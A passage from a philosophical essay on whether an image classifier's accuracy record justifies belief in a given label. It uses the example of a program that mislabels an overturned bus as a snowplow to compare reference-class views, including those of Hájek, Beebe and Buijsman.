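Indicators could still give someone a reason for doubt. If the developers know that their training pictures show vehicles only in normal positions, they can warn the recovery company before it has recorded any errors. Safety is more useful for judging labels that turn out to be right. Suppose the program correctly labels a picture of a snowplow for the company. The company could easily have received a picture of an overturned bus that got the same label, so its belief that the picture shows a snowplow is unsafe, although the same belief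 might be safe at the traffic authority.

### Unknown or undefined

Some of the disagreement disappears once someone describes the cases fully. For example, the program will correctly label some share of the pictures of overturned buses that the recovery company receives next year, but nobody knows that share yet. Both Hájek and someone who believes in a single true probability can accept this, because the description specifies the reference class and the company's work determines the mix of pictures in it.

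The success rate for the class "overturned buses" can depend on how often each angle occurs, which the class's name doesn't determine. Alcorn's method counts every angle equally, including a bus standing on its nose, while real overturned buses usually come to rest on their side or roof. If someone asks only about "this label", no class has been given either, and Hájek would say that the question has no answer yet. Beebe's rule gives 0%, though nobody could know that without finding out what the picture shows. For Buijsman, there is an answer once the distance function, the radius and the mix are settled, so he needs a reason to think that one choice is correct.

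The approaches also differ on whether the program's success with upright vehicles is evidence about the overturned bus. If a reliabilist defines the process by the believer's evidence, the belief is one more case of trusting the label "snowplow", so the record for that label applies directly. The other approaches treat the bus as a case that the record may not cover, so they need an assumption about how it relates to the old cases. Reweighting assumes that the old source contained such cases and only the mix has changed. Buijsman's method assumes that success on similar inputs is what matters. A causal account might assume that the program identifies vehicles by their parts, which look much the same upside down. Developers can test some of these assumptions, for example by turning old pictures upside down and checking whether the labels change.

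The most direct test would be to count the correct labels on the company's own pictures. With 400 independently drawn pictures of overturned buses, Hoeffding's bound gives a margin of about 7 percentage points. All sides could accept the result as an estimate for that class and mix of pictures. If the program got only 12 of the 400 right, nobody could reasonably keep using the 92% for the company's overturned buses. But the count wouldn't settle whether the first person to read "snowplow" had a justified belief, because it doesn't determine which process type or range matters for justification.

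The count also wouldn't settle whether the probability had been unknown or undefined. One philosopher could say that the count helped to reveal a probability the label had all along, while another could say that it measured the success rate for just one of the many classes the label belongs to. Both would expect the same results from the next 400 pictures, so more counting wouldn't decide between them.

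But they might act differently before the count. Someone who thinks the probability is merely unknown may give a best guess for "this label" without saying which cases the guess covers, while someone who thinks it is undefined has to name a class and a mix first. An insurer who guesses that 30% of the recovery company's "snowplow" labels will be right next year can check that guess against the company's records. A guess of 30% for this label alone can't be checked that way, because the label is either right or wrong.
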